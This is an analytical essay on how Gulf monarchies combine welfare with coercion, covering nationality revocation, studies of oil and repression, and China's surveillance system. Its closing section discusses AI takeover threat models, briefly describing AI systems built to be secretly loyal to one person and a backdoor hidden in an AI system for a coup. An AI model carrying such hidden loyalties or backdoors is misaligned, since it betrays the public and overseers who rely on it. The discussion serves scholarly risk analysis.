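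The clearest attempt to use nationality as a threat was against Musallam al-Barrak, a former member of parliament and a Kuwaiti by origin. He left for Turkey before a trial for criticising state policy, and the government reportedly gave him a month to return or lose his nationality. Unlike the naturalised wives, he could keep it by complying.

Stockwood names eight people who lost their nationality in this way, and the journalist Ahmed Shihab-Eldin, whom Kuwait detained over his posts about the war, is a ninth. The list is incomplete, and some victims are too frightened to speak. But even if the true number were 50 times higher, critics would be less than 1 per cent of the more than 50,000 people affected. The Kuwaiti campaign as a whole is therefore not a punishment for dissent, though it has given the state a convenient way to punish dissenters.

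Exiles are hard to punish by withdrawing benefits because they have already given most of them up, but their families still have benefits to lose. Someone willing to give up his own passport may stay silent to protect his father's pension. The activist Fawaz al-Kathiri lost his nationality in July 2025 while seeking refuge in Britain, and in 2026 the authorities extended the decision to his father, his children and other relatives.

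The UAE has used the same method against the families of prisoners. Mohammed al-Siddiq, one of the Islamists convicted in the 2013 mass trial, had lost his nationality in 2011. In March 2016 the authorities revoked the nationality of three of his children. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that relatives of other Emirati dissidents had faced travel bans and had trouble renewing identity papers and finding work. Punishing relatives may work better than threatening the dissidents themselves, because relatives who fear for their own jobs have a reason to tell the dissidents to stop.

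### Bahrain's revocations and reinstatements

Bahrain took nationality away from far fewer people than Kuwait did, but more often for political reasons. In November 2012 the authorities revoked the nationality of 31 people, including two former opposition members of parliament. In January 2015 they did the same to 72 more, on a list that mixed activists and journalists with men who had joined Islamic State. In June 2016 they revoked the nationality of Isa Qassim, the country's leading Shia cleric.

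By early 2019, human rights groups had counted nearly 1,000 cases in which Bahrain revoked a person's citizenship. Many came from terrorism trials, including one in April 2019 in which a court revoked the citizenship of 138 defendants. Some of those convicted may have been violent, so the total does not measure how many peaceful critics Bahrain punished.

On 21 April 2019 King Hamad of Bahrain restored the nationality of 551 people, possibly in response to foreign criticism. The decision was a relief to them, but it also made their nationality a personal favour from the king. People who have lost their nationality once and regained it have a strong reason to avoid offending him again.

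The 2026 war brought more measures of this kind. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights recorded cases across the Gulf and neighbouring countries of people losing their nationality or residence permits, being deported, or being unable to return. It says the grounds for wartime prosecutions included a relative's activity that the authorities considered hostile. Foreign residents who lose their residence permits can lose their jobs and homes as quickly as citizens who lose their nationality.

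### Whether keeping quiet protects anyone

Mass revocation may weaken the threat to critics, because people who stay quiet can lose their nationality too. Tens of thousands of Kuwaiti wives lost theirs without having said anything about politics. In a hypothetical case where losing nationality costs a person $30,000 a year, if 10 per cent of critics lose it and nobody else does, speaking out costs an average of $3,000 a year. If 8 per cent of quiet people also lose it, staying quiet costs an average of $2,400, so speaking out costs only $600 more.

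Kuwaitis may not have become less afraid, because nobody knows the real chances of losing citizenship. People wait for the lists in the gazette, and citizenship can come to feel like "a daily test of loyalty", in the words of the Lebanese outlet Daraj. Someone who thinks officials look harder at critics' files will keep quiet even if those files get no extra scrutiny.

A review of everyone's ancestry also gives officials a pretext for punishing critics, because few families can easily prove where a great-grandfather lived in 1920. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights describes a man whom the authorities arrested on his way to Friday prayers and forced to take a blood test. They told him that his DNA did not match his father's, and all his children and grandchildren lost their nationality. Officials could test a critic's family in the same way and call the result fraud. The official grounds therefore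 do not reliably show the motive, and more of the victims may be critics than the known cases suggest.

A proper test would compare outspoken and quiet people with similar family histories, but the Kuwaiti government has not published the data needed. For now, the evidence that Gulf states withdraw benefits *because of* dissent comes from individual cases and from Bahrain's mass dismissal of strikers in 2011. Most of the public employees dismissed then soon got their jobs back.

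### Universal and discretionary benefits

Caplan points out that shared benefits give nobody a selfish reason to be loyal. They are also hard to use as threats against one person. A government can hardly charge a dissident more for petrol, and when the Saudi king extends the Citizen Account, he extends it for everyone who qualifies. But a manager in a government office can dismiss one employee, refuse a promotion or pass over an application without giving a reason. Jobs, housing and state contracts should therefore deter criticism better than subsidies do, even if the subsidies cost more.

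This gives a ruler who wants control a reason to prefer discretionary benefits. Gulf rulers have nonetheless spent heavily on benefits for all citizens, which is hard to explain if they see welfare only as a means of control. They may want to be popular, fear unrest over prices, or believe that citizens have a right to share in the oil. Albertus and colleagues can reply that universal benefits also create dependence, but if every benefit is considered coercive, no evidence could count against their argument. It is more useful to ask whether a particular person could lose a particular benefit for speaking out.

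Dependence alone does not make a benefit coercive. A retired Norwegian may live entirely on a state pension, but no official can stop it as punishment for a letter to a newspaper, and if one tried, a court would restore it. Clear rules, enforced by someone other than the government, protect the pensioner.

In Kuwait, free health care is universal only among citizens, and the government decides who is a citizen. Hospitals cannot refuse to treat citizens for criticizing the government, but they will turn away a critic who no longer has a valid identity card. The power to revoke nationality therefore makes even universal benefits conditional, including those the government could not otherwise threaten to withdraw. Judicial review could limit this power by requiring evidence and allowing appeals, but courts have been unable to review such decisions since April 2026.

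## What studies of many countries find about oil, benefits, surveillance and repression

Bahrain's sectarian divide, the Saudi succession and Kuwaiti ideas about who belongs to the nation affect how these governments treat people. The six Gulf states are too few to separate such local causes from the effects of oil money, so political scientists have compared oil states with a hundred or more other countries. Most of these comparisons find that oil is associated with less democracy and more state violence. But they measure welfare poorly or not at all. The most detailed study of whether surveillance replaces welfare is about China, which does not depend on oil revenue.

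### Low taxes, high spending and soldiers

The idea that oil helps autocrats stay in power long rested on case studies from the Middle East, where nearly every government was autocratic anyway. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested it on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured oil by fuel exports as a share of the economy. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic five years later, after accounting for factors including income, religion and earlier democracy scores. For a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, he estimated that oil lowered the score by 1.5 points.

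Ross then looked at how oil might do this. One possibility is a *rentier effect*, in which low taxes and generous spending give people less reason to demand a say in government. Another is a *repression effect*, in which people want democracy as much as people elsewhere do, but oil pays for the forces that stop them. Both could happen at once. To test each explanation, Ross added a measure of it to the calculation. If oil works through low taxes, for example, then accounting for taxes should shrink oil's remaining effect.

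| Measure added | Explanation it tests | Change in oil's estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on goods, income and profits, as a share of government revenue | Rentier: low taxes | 17% smaller |
| Government purchases and wages, as a share of the economy | Rentier: spending that reduces dissent | 7% smaller |
| Government's share of the economy | Rentier: no room for independent groups | None |
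| Military spending, as a share of the economy | Repression | 6% smaller |
| Military personnel, as a share of the labour force | Repression | 7% larger |

Low taxes explain more than anything else in the table, but most of oil's effect is unexplained. The evidence that repression explains part of it is weak. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have larger ones, and the military data cover only 1985 to 1995. Ross calls his tests of the explanations "suggestive, not conclusive".

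The tax effect was also brief. Ross found no effect two or three years after a tax rise, and concluded that people respond at once or not at all. King Salman may have expected an immediate response when he raised state employees' pay within days of introducing value-added tax.

Ross's spending measure does not separate benefits from policing. It includes defence and the wages of soldiers and police, but not cash payments to households. It would therefore count the 60,000 Interior Ministry jobs that King Abdullah created in 2011 as spending that reduces dissent, but leave out the Citizen Account.

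His oil measure also ranks the Gulf states oddly, because it captures how much a country depends on oil rather than how much its ruler can give away. In the mid-1990s fuel exports equalled about 46 per cent of the economy in both Kuwait and Bahrain, and 34 per cent in Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Yet in 2020 the oil and gas rent per citizen was about 22 times higher in Qatar than in Bahrain.

### State violence

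A government can deny people a vote without torturing them, so later researchers measured repression directly. De Soysa and Binningsbø (2009), in *The Devil's Excrement as Social Cement*, found that countries rich in oil and minerals had more political terror between 1980 and 2002, regardless of how autocratic they were or whether they were at war. The effect was weaker in countries with more economic freedom. That pattern is hard to see in the UAE, which has an economy open to foreign trade but has held mass trials of dissidents.

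One reason oil might lead to violence is that a ruler who lives on oil doesn't depend on taxes. A ruler who does depend on them loses money when he kills or imprisons taxpayers, and he loses more if other people see this and become less willing to pay. DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, tested this argument on 141 countries between 1977 and 1999, using a scale from 0 to 8 that combines killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment by the state.

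Countries that earned more than a third of their export income from fuel scored moderately worse. Being an oil exporter raised the chance of a score of 4 by about six percentage points but barely changed the chance of the very worst scores. DeMeritt and Young suggest that oil-rich rulers hold back from extreme violence because it provokes later unrest, which oil does nothing to reduce.

Some of DeMeritt and Young's other results make their study less useful for the Gulf. Higher oil and gas rents per person went with more killing and torture, but not with more political imprisonment, which is the kind of repression Gulf governments use most. When they allowed for the Middle East and North Africa being both oil-rich and repressive, the effect of rents per person was statistically significant for only one of their three measures of repression. The simpler comparison between oil exporters and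 other countries still held for all three.

DeMeritt and Young also mention Saudi Arabia as an exception, a country with enough oil and few enough people to buy off its opposition instead of repressing it. Their explanation treats benefits and coercion as substitutes, an assumption that King Abdullah's response to the unrest of 2011 had already made doubtful.

Oil wealth may also weaken everyday freedoms. Wigley (2018), in *Is there a resource curse for private liberties?*, studied freedom of movement, freedom of religion, property rights and freedom from forced labour in 162 countries from 1932 to 2003. Greater petroleum wealth was associated with weaker protection of these freedoms, and a country's level of democracy did not explain most of this link. Wigley argues that governments with oil face less pressure to protect these freedoms and have more money to enforce restrictions on them.

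Saudi travel bans and the sponsorship of migrant workers fit this finding well. Other restrictions in the Gulf have older causes, such as the Saudi royal family's alliance with conservative clerics, which began about two centuries before anyone found oil there.

### Repression before the money arrives

Carey, Bell and colleagues (2022), in *Oil discoveries, civil war, and preventive state repression*, found that repression rises in the years between the discovery of new oil reserves and the time when the state can use them. Because the rise comes before the money does, it suggests that oil does not lead to repression only by paying for it. They explain that a government about to become much richer will soon be harder to overthrow, which gives its opponents a reason to rebel now, and that the government knows this and represses them first.

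This is hard to reconcile with the view that generosity and coercion coexist only because one large income pays for both, since the new income has not arrived in those years. However, a government might borrow against its reserves. The explanation also assumes that opponents are capable of rebellion, and it is of little use for understanding the Gulf today, where companies found the largest fields generations ago and most of the critics in prison are there for something they wrote.

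Bove, Platteau and Sekeris (2018), in *Political repression in autocratic regimes*, use oil discoveries to help isolate oil's effect on repression. Oil production and repression could be linked because repressive governments choose to pump more oil. Discoveries depend more on luck, so they are better evidence of what oil itself does.

Their model separates repression of the population from purges of the elite. A ruler controls wealth Y. He pays a total of E to the elites who support him, spends r on repressing the population, and keeps the rest. People will not attempt a revolution if

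r ≥ (lφ ÷ (1 + lφ)) × (Y − E)

Here l is how effectively people can organise against the ruler, and φ is the share of the country's wealth that would survive a revolution. If both equal 1, a ruler with wealth of 100 who pays the elites 20 must spend 40 on repression to deter a revolution. If his wealth doubles and he still pays the elites 20, he must spend 90, because the revolutionaries would have much more to win.

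Elites who support the ruler also make it harder for the population to organise. A purge saves the ruler money, but he loses this help when he needs it most. The model therefore predicts that richer rulers repress the population more and purge their elites less, and Bove and colleagues find support for both predictions in worldwide data. The prediction about purges roughly fits the contrast between Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

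The ruler in this model gives ordinary people nothing, which is a serious omission for the Gulf. If he gave the population some of the wealth, revolutionaries would have less to seize. In the example with wealth of 200, giving people 40 that they would keep whether or not there was a revolution would cut the spending he needs on repression from 90 to 70. Welfare would then substitute for repression, though it would cost twice as much as it saved.

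### Doubts about the effect of oil

The estimated effect of oil on democracy depends a good deal on what a researcher compares. When Ross compared each country only with itself over time, he found no significant effect. This method removes lasting differences between countries, such as religion or colonial history, which might otherwise be mistaken for effects of oil. But it also removes the contrast between countries that have long had oil and those that never had any, and in most Gulf states neither the oil nor the autocracy changed much between 1971 and 1997.

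O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect of oil rents per person on democracy, civil liberties or political rights. Ross (2015) reviewed the field and reported that most studies find some harm from natural resources, but that a sizeable minority attribute this finding to a statistical artefact.

To avoid some of these problems, *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy 2019) estimates the effects of oil using the location of sedimentary basins, which are the only places petroleum can form and which no government chooses. It finds that oil impedes democracy and increases corruption. It finds no evidence that oil leads to more coup attempts or purges, which is compatible with Bove and colleagues' finding that oil leads to fewer purges. Basins may still cluster in regions that share other obstacles to democracy,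 but the result makes it less likely that autocracy explains the oil rather than the reverse.

### Seats in parliament

Rulers can also win over opponents by giving them positions in political parties and a legislature. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014), in *A Dictator's Toolkit*, found that dictators who do this censor less but torture and imprison more. Once opponents join these institutions, the ruler can see who they are and how much support they have, so he has less need to silence everyone. But rivals can use their positions to build a following, which gives him a reason to use force against them individually.

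This is some of the best statistical evidence that co-optation and violence can increase together. But it concerns seats in parliament, whereas most Gulf co-optation consists of salaries, houses and contracts. Unlike a seat, a subsidised mortgage does not help a clerk make speeches, attract supporters or gain power over anyone. The closest Gulf equivalents of a seat are the positions that Saudi princes and tycoons held before 2017, such as command of the National Guard or control of a television network.

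By this measure, Gulf rulers co-opt very little, since all six states ban parties and several have closed or weakened their assemblies. If Frantz and Kendall-Taylor's finding held in the Gulf, we would expect heavy censorship but relatively little torture and political imprisonment. The Gulf states do censor heavily, but Bahrain also imprisoned many political opponents in 2011, and Saudi Arabia has done so since 2017.

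Legislatures may reduce violence. Rivera (2017), in *Authoritarian Institutions and State Repression*, studied non-democracies from 1976 to 2007 and found less repression in those with an elected legislature and more in those with opposition parties. Countries with both were less repressive than countries with opposition parties alone. Perhaps the violence that Frantz and Kendall-Taylor found comes mainly from rulers' fear of parties.

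Kuwait fits Rivera's finding better, since it began stripping large numbers of people of their nationality only after the emir suspended the elected assembly. However, Rivera measured physical abuse, which does not include loss of nationality, and the emir may have suspended the assembly partly because he already wanted to do things it would have opposed.

### China's Golden Shield

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) examines what happens when a government gets better at watching people, which the studies of oil and parliaments do not show. It starts from the dictator's lack of information. A few radicals will protest whatever the government gives them. Many more moderates will join in only if they are unhappy enough, and a protest needs both groups to succeed. A dictator who cannot tell them apart provides welfare for everyone to keep the moderates at home. Once he can identify the radicals,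 he can arrest them and has less need to please the rest.

Suppose a town has 990 moderates and 10 radicals, and it takes at least three radicals to organise a protest. Welfare costs 1 per person, or 1,000 in total, and an arrest costs 20. If the police can find only half of the radicals, five remain free and the ruler has to pay for welfare. If better surveillance lets the police find nine, he can prevent the protest for 180.

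Xu tested this with the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase, completed in some places by 2005, gave local police population databases, tools for monitoring the internet, and identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. The system alerted local police when someone blacklisted for petitioning the authorities booked a ticket to Beijing, so the police could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts in three waves, in 2008, 2010 and 2012.

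The average Chinese county has about 500,000 people. Its government pays for welfare and local police from a limited budget, and its leaders' careers depend on keeping order, so Xu treats counties as miniature dictatorships. The central government paid for most of the surveillance system. Some counties got the system before others, so Xu could compare how the earlier and later counties changed over the same years.

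| Outcome | Years of data | Estimated effect of surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on police, prosecutors and courts | 1994–2007 | 3.6% to 11.6% higher |
| Arrests of political activists | 2006–2017 | About 0.1 more per county per year, against an average of 0.13 |
| Spending on welfare and on agriculture | 1994–2007 | Slower growth |
| Spending on education | 1994–2007 | No clear effect |
| Hospital beds | 2006–2017 | 2.4% fewer than expected |
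| Welfare centres, their beds, and pupils in school | 2006–2017 | No clear effect |

The range for security spending comes from two methods. The higher figure is based on the assumption that counties with and without the system would have followed the same trend if none had received it. The lower figure allows for the possibility that counties with high security spending were more likely to get the system early. A third method, which gives more weight to counties with similar histories, yields an increase of 6.9 per cent.

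The increase in arrests is small, about one more activist per county every ten years, but it nearly doubles the usual rate. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from surveillance, but could not test which was true. In either case, a fall in arrests would be a sign of more effective control.

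Welfare spending rose everywhere, but more slowly in counties where the police had the new surveillance system. Xu rejects the explanation that these counties had less money left after paying for more policing, because the combined shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 per cent larger than the increase in security spending. But the welfare shortfall alone was only about 7 per cent larger than that increase, and the estimate for education could easily be due to chance. Tighter budgets may therefore explain more of the result than Xu allows.

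The study has other weak points. Xu identified the places that finished the first phase early from awards that the ministry gave to about 40 local police bureaus for excellent work. Bureaus that win awards may have ambitious chiefs who would have obtained bigger budgets anyway, although spending had followed similar trends in both groups before 2005. The spending data end only two years after 2005. Among the public goods in the second phase, the largest shortfalls were in harvests of cotton and oil crops, which Xu uses as a sign of government support for farming, but harvests also fall when a growing city builds on its fields.

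The most important limit for the Gulf is that Xu applies the theory only to stable dictatorships that do not depend on rent. These governments can seldom afford to buy support person by person, so they have to choose between welfare for everyone and arrests for a few. A Gulf ruler can also give or refuse benefits to individuals. Better surveillance helps him decide whom to arrest, whom to reward and whose benefits to threaten, so it could make individual benefits more useful to him instead of replacing them.

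Venezuela, another oil state, shows how this can work. In 2004 the government of Hugo Chávez obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and sent them to offices throughout the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use computer program. Officials could now look up how each person had acted, so the government did not need to arrest millions of people. According to research cited by Xu, the earnings of those identified as his opponents then fell by 5 per cent, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

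Chinese county leaders resemble the ruler in the worked example who uses cheaper coercion to save money. Gulf rulers with large oil incomes have less need to save. Saudi Arabia bought Pegasus in 2017, the same year it began the Citizen Account, and it has kept making the account's payments. This suggests that a ruler with enough money may see no reason to choose between transfers and coercion. It does not refute Xu, because the payments partly made up for subsidy cuts and Saudi Arabia falls outside the scope of the theory.

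### Whether surveillance makes people quieter

Xu's theory assumes that better surveillance helps a government prevent protest. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* presents a model in which it can have the opposite effect. In the model, the government does not know how people feel and has to decide whether to repress them. Surveillance frightens people into silence if they expect a well-informed government to repress more.

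But because surveillance also means the government will notice what people do, it gives those who want a political or economic problem addressed more reason to speak up. Public information about the problem helps them act together. Because they coordinate, the government learns less from their behaviour, and on average it represses less. Surveillance can therefore produce fear or protest, depending on how much repression people expect.

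Something like this may have happened in April 2017, when the government restored state employees' allowances. Saudis could have concluded that it was reading their online complaints and would respond to them. In later years, long prison sentences gave them good reason to expect punishment instead.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2021) uses declassified files from communist Poland and finds that communities exposed to secret police officers were more likely to organise protests but carried out less sabotage. People who knew officers were watching may have found secret resistance too risky and turned to open protest. In China, by contrast, Xu (2023) finds that digital surveillance suppresses political participation. Xu adds that this surveillance can spread quickly with little resistance because it does not intrude on people's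 lives.

The difference may be that Poles could see who was watching them. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two survey experiments in China with more than 2,000 people in total. They argue that people's reactions depend on how intrusive surveillance is and whether people realise that the state intends to control them. Gulf governments use both hidden and visible surveillance. Pegasus is designed to go unnoticed, but a policeman who stops migrant workers to look through their phones is at least as visible as a Polish secret policeman. The workers have not protested in response, probably because protesters could lose their jobs and be deported.

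### What averages can say about six monarchies

On average, oil states are more violent than other countries, or at best no different. They should be less violent if oil-rich rulers generally used their money to win support and so needed less force. Desai and colleagues found that non-tax income is also associated with more welfare and fewer political rights. These results count against the simplest form of substitution, in which a rich ruler buys consent and leaves people alone, but they do not show whether welfare makes repression more effective.

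An average across many countries can also be wrong about the Gulf. Qatar has the most oil money per citizen of the six Gulf states and Bahrain the least, but their record on repression is closer to the reverse, since no Qatari crackdown compares with Bahrain's in 2011. A comparison that puts all oil exporters in one category cannot show this difference.

Ross's figures suggest that something besides oil makes the Arabian Peninsula less democratic. When he allowed for a separate effect of being on the peninsula, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60 per cent. The six monarchies and Yemen were almost four points less democratic, on the ten-point scale, than their oil, income and religion would predict. Hereditary rule, small citizen populations and foreign military protection could all be part of the reason. But the peninsula has so much oil that statistical methods can barely separate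 the effect of oil from the effect of location.

The oil studies that measure violence directly also use old data, mostly ending between 1999 and 2002, before social media and before any Gulf state bought Pegasus. The scale that DeMeritt and Young used does not cover a travel ban, a hacked phone or the loss of a passport. It would count Salma al-Shehab's 34-year sentence for her posts as political imprisonment, but would not capture the effect on people who stopped posting after reading about it.

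Comparing places within one country, as Xu did, would suit the Gulf better than another worldwide average. Researchers would need figures on policing and benefits for each district or ministry, from before and after officials there began using a new surveillance system. Xu found most of the spending figures in Chinese statistical yearbooks, but outside researchers have no comparable records for any of the six monarchies.

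## Would a controller of superintelligence be generous and coercive at once?

Even the richest ruler in the Gulf depends on other people. He has to pay police officers, trust bodyguards and watch his relatives. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to end much of this dependence. They worry especially about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, and about what a person or small group would do with sole control of it. Such a controller could probably give everyone a comfortable life and also watch everyone. It is less clear whether the comfort would make threats and punishment rarer.

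The question assumes that someone could stay in control of superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects that whichever country or company gets superintelligence first will be able to defeat all its rivals easily. The second expects humans to lose control of the technology, which would leave no human controller. The third expects AI to replace many workers without giving anyone such dominance. A ruler with no rivals is possible only if the first camp is right, but AI could make any government less dependent on its citizens.

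### How AI writers use rentier states

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments look after people largely because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and staff the offices and courts. A government that got all this from AI would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues see rentier states as a partial example, since a government funded by oil can do without its citizens' taxes and use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal, though it still needs people to run the state.

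Kulveit and colleagues argue that human security forces restrain a government in two ways. The government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that its soldiers and police come from, and individuals can refuse orders. Bahrain's rulers have partly escaped the first restraint by recruiting from one sect. Refusal has occasionally mattered, as when some Americans in the UAE's hacking unit objected to spying on other Americans. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator could escape both restraints with an army and police force of robots "designed to follow orders with total loyalty".

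In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in money and can threaten their power. AI that replaces workers removes the first reason, much as oil does. They expect AI's effect to be stronger than oil's. An oil state has some reason to educate its people for the day the oil runs out, but AI will not run out, and it can also replace officials and soldiers.

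Beblawi and other early theorists of the rentier state started from the same lack of taxes but predicted nearly the opposite, that the government would spend heavily on citizens to keep them content. Both predictions concern a ruler who does not need people's money, but they differ on whether he still has to worry about unrest.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how someone might gain such power. They warn, in passages quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that a few company executives or officials could end up with sole access to the most advanced AI, and that someone could build AI systems that appear to serve the public but are secretly loyal to one person. They consider leaders inside AI projects the greatest risk.

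### Most Saudis and Omanis are not destitute

Some AI writers exaggerate how badly oil states treat their citizens. In *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Severe poverty did become widespread in Venezuela when its economy collapsed in the 2010s, but the claim is wrong about the two Gulf states. Income per resident in 2017 was about $56,000 in Saudi Arabia and $41,000 in Oman. Averages can hide poverty, and some Saudis are poor, but the Citizen Account alone pays about $2.60 a day for each person it covers. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, nearly three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, according to figures in *The Intelligence Curse*. Saudis also have free hospitals and schools, and many have state salaries.

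*The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that shows how differently oil states can turn out. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil wealth to itself, it fell only from 263 to 109.

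Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to keep the money for themselves unless they fear losing power. They find that credible threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies, and Oman in particular, to build welfare states. If they are right, the Gulf's generosity is a poor guide to what a ruler with nothing to fear would do. Drago and Laine draw this conclusion, and add that a regime that has bought off a revolt can always go back to repression, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could make uprisings hopeless.

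Qatar is harder to explain this way, because its government raised pay sharply in 2011 although almost nobody there had protested. But Qatar's rulers had just seen crowds drive out two Arab presidents, so they may have been afraid too.

### If generosity cost almost nothing

People who are hopeful about a human controller often start from abundance. Their argument has three premises:

1. With superintelligence, keeping everyone fed, housed and healthy would take a tiny part of the controller's resources.
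2. The controller cares at least slightly about other people, or about what they think of him.
3. Someone who cares slightly will pay a tiny cost.

If all three are true, he will be generous however much he spends on control, because he will have enough wealth for both. But this gives him no reason to use less coercion.

Cheap welfare could reduce coercion if coercion stayed expensive. In the earlier worked example, a ruler who wanted only the original level of security would cut coercion from 50 units to 5 if transfers became a hundred times cheaper. But AI seems likely to make both cheaper, and if coercion also became a hundred times cheaper, he would buy 50 units of each, as before, for a hundredth of the cost.

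The best objection to the argument is that the controller may not care about people's welfare. Equatorial Guinea's president could have paid for many more clinics and hardly noticed the expense. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson points out that people willing to seize power are more likely than most to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and that some may be vengeful or sadistic. The controller also might not always see generosity as a tiny sacrifice. He might want the same land and energy for his own projects, and *The Intelligence Curse* warns that human greed has no natural stopping point.

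The Gulf offers some support for the argument. Qatar, which has the most oil money per citizen, has had less need than Saudi Arabia to ration its benefits. But wealth has not made Gulf rulers generous to everyone they govern. Kuwait has only about 6 stateless Bidoon for every 100 citizens. Giving them the same benefits as citizens would add little to state spending, yet Kuwait has not recognised them as citizens. A controller who cared about some people might exclude others in the same way, even if including them cost him almost nothing.

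No Gulf state offers a test of what happens when welfare is nearly free, because even the richest government there has to pay for it. Governments across the region cut subsidies after oil prices fell in 2014.

### If surveillance could prevent all unrest

A more pessimistic argument is that a controller of superintelligence would stop paying for welfare because it would have no political use. Rulers provide welfare largely to prevent unrest, but he could detect any plan to protest and stop it before anyone reached the street. He would not need people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers either.

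Eibl and Hertog's work supports the premise about motives. Kulveit and colleagues argue for the premise about surveillance, suggesting that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put any pressure on the government. The conclusion resembles Xu's finding that better surveillance in Chinese counties was associated with slower growth in welfare spending, though Xu's theory covers only states that do not depend on rents.

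If the argument is right, generosity and coercion are substitutes, and a controller of superintelligence would choose coercion because it would take so little effort. Few people might go to prison, since hardly anyone would get far enough to be arrested. A low number of prisoners would be a poor measure of how afraid people were, as any count of prisoners is.

However, a ruler may provide welfare for reasons other than preventing unrest. He may want people to love him, feel a religious duty to help the poor, or take pride in a prosperous country. A ruler with perfect surveillance could still have these motives, and abundance would let him satisfy them with a tiny share of his wealth. The pessimistic argument therefore works only if the controller has no such motives, or if they are too weak for him to give up even that share.

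Gulf governments have sometimes kept paying people who could hardly threaten them. Kuwait promised continued benefits to most of the naturalised wives whose nationality it took away, even though it had no elected assembly for them to vote for. But many of these women have Kuwaiti husbands and children, whom the government may not want to anger. Saudi Arabia's record is mixed. It has kept up the Citizen Account since buying Pegasus, but it also tripled value-added tax after several years of arrests.

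None of these governments has surveillance good enough to prevent all unrest, so their behaviour cannot show how a government that did would act. They also depend on human police, and hiring police is also a way to distribute welfare, as when King Abdullah created new Interior Ministry posts in 2011. A controller with automated police could expand his security forces without creating any jobs.

### If nobody could challenge the controller

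Davidson also gives a reason for hope. Ruthless people often harm others because they gain something by it. Someone who already leads the world and has every material comfort has less to gain, so he might behave better once his power is secure. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Rulers repress people to keep power or to take their wealth.
2. A controller of superintelligence could not lose power whatever anyone said or did, and would already have all the wealth he wanted.
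3. He would know that he was safe.

Because the controller would be secure, he would have no reason to repress anyone. Coercion would fall just as far if he gave people nothing.

The model by Bove and colleagues gives the same result. In it, the amount a ruler must spend on repression depends on how effectively people can organise against him. If they cannot organise at all, he needs to spend nothing, however much wealth there is to seize. But something has to stop them from organising, and if that is constant monitoring and armed drones, the controller cannot switch these off without losing the safety that was supposed to make him gentle. He might rarely use force, but people would still live under the threat of it, which is a form of coercion.

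Rulers also punish insults, disobedience and imagined threats. Examples from the Gulf include the death sentence for Mohammed al-Ghamdi, the retired teacher with ten followers; the attack on the satirist Ghanem Al-Masarir in London; and the UAE's second trial of men who had already spent about a decade in prison.

Most of these cases could also be attempts to stay in power. Jailing a harmless teacher may frighten people who are not harmless, and a satirist with hundreds of millions of views could damage a ruler's standing. The cases show that Gulf states punish people who pose no threat themselves, but not that they would still do so if nobody posed a threat. Anojan Sivarasa's death sentence for blasphemy, later overturned, is harder to explain as an attempt to keep power. A controller with strong religious or moral convictions might likewise punish people for acts he considered wicked, even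 if he felt completely safe.

The Gulf offers no test of how a ruler would behave if nobody could challenge him. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 by overthrowing his father, and Qatar's crown prince did the same in 1995. Crown Prince Mohammed of Saudi Arabia is perhaps the closest to being beyond challenge. He had removed his main rivals by the end of 2017, yet the harshest known sentences for online posts came between 2021 and 2023. This is only weak evidence against the idea that security makes rulers gentler, because he could still fear a coup, an assassin or an economic crisis.

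A controller of superintelligence might not feel safe either. Amadori and colleagues describe how an engineer could hide a backdoor in an AI system and use it for a sudden coup. Someone who had gained power through secretly loyal AI would know that others could do the same. He would have little to fear from ordinary people but a lot to fear from the few with access to his systems. Coercion might then fall mainly on insiders, as it did at the Ritz-Carlton, where the Saudi state detained some of the people it had treated most generously. If a small group shared control, each member would have reason to watch the others.

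### Welfare received and welfare secured

Even if the controller provided well for everyone, their welfare would be secure only if it continued after they displeased him or he changed his mind. The naturalised wives in Kuwait whose state jobs became annual contracts still receive welfare, but it is less secure than before.

*The Intelligence Curse* warns against any arrangement in which people are comfortable but have no power. If the one actor in control turns out to be corrupt, or hands over to someone who is, nobody else can fix the problem. Norway is the usual example of oil wealth reaching ordinary people, and its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per person. But as *The Intelligence Curse* notes, Norway was already a stable democracy with working courts and an active press when it found oil.

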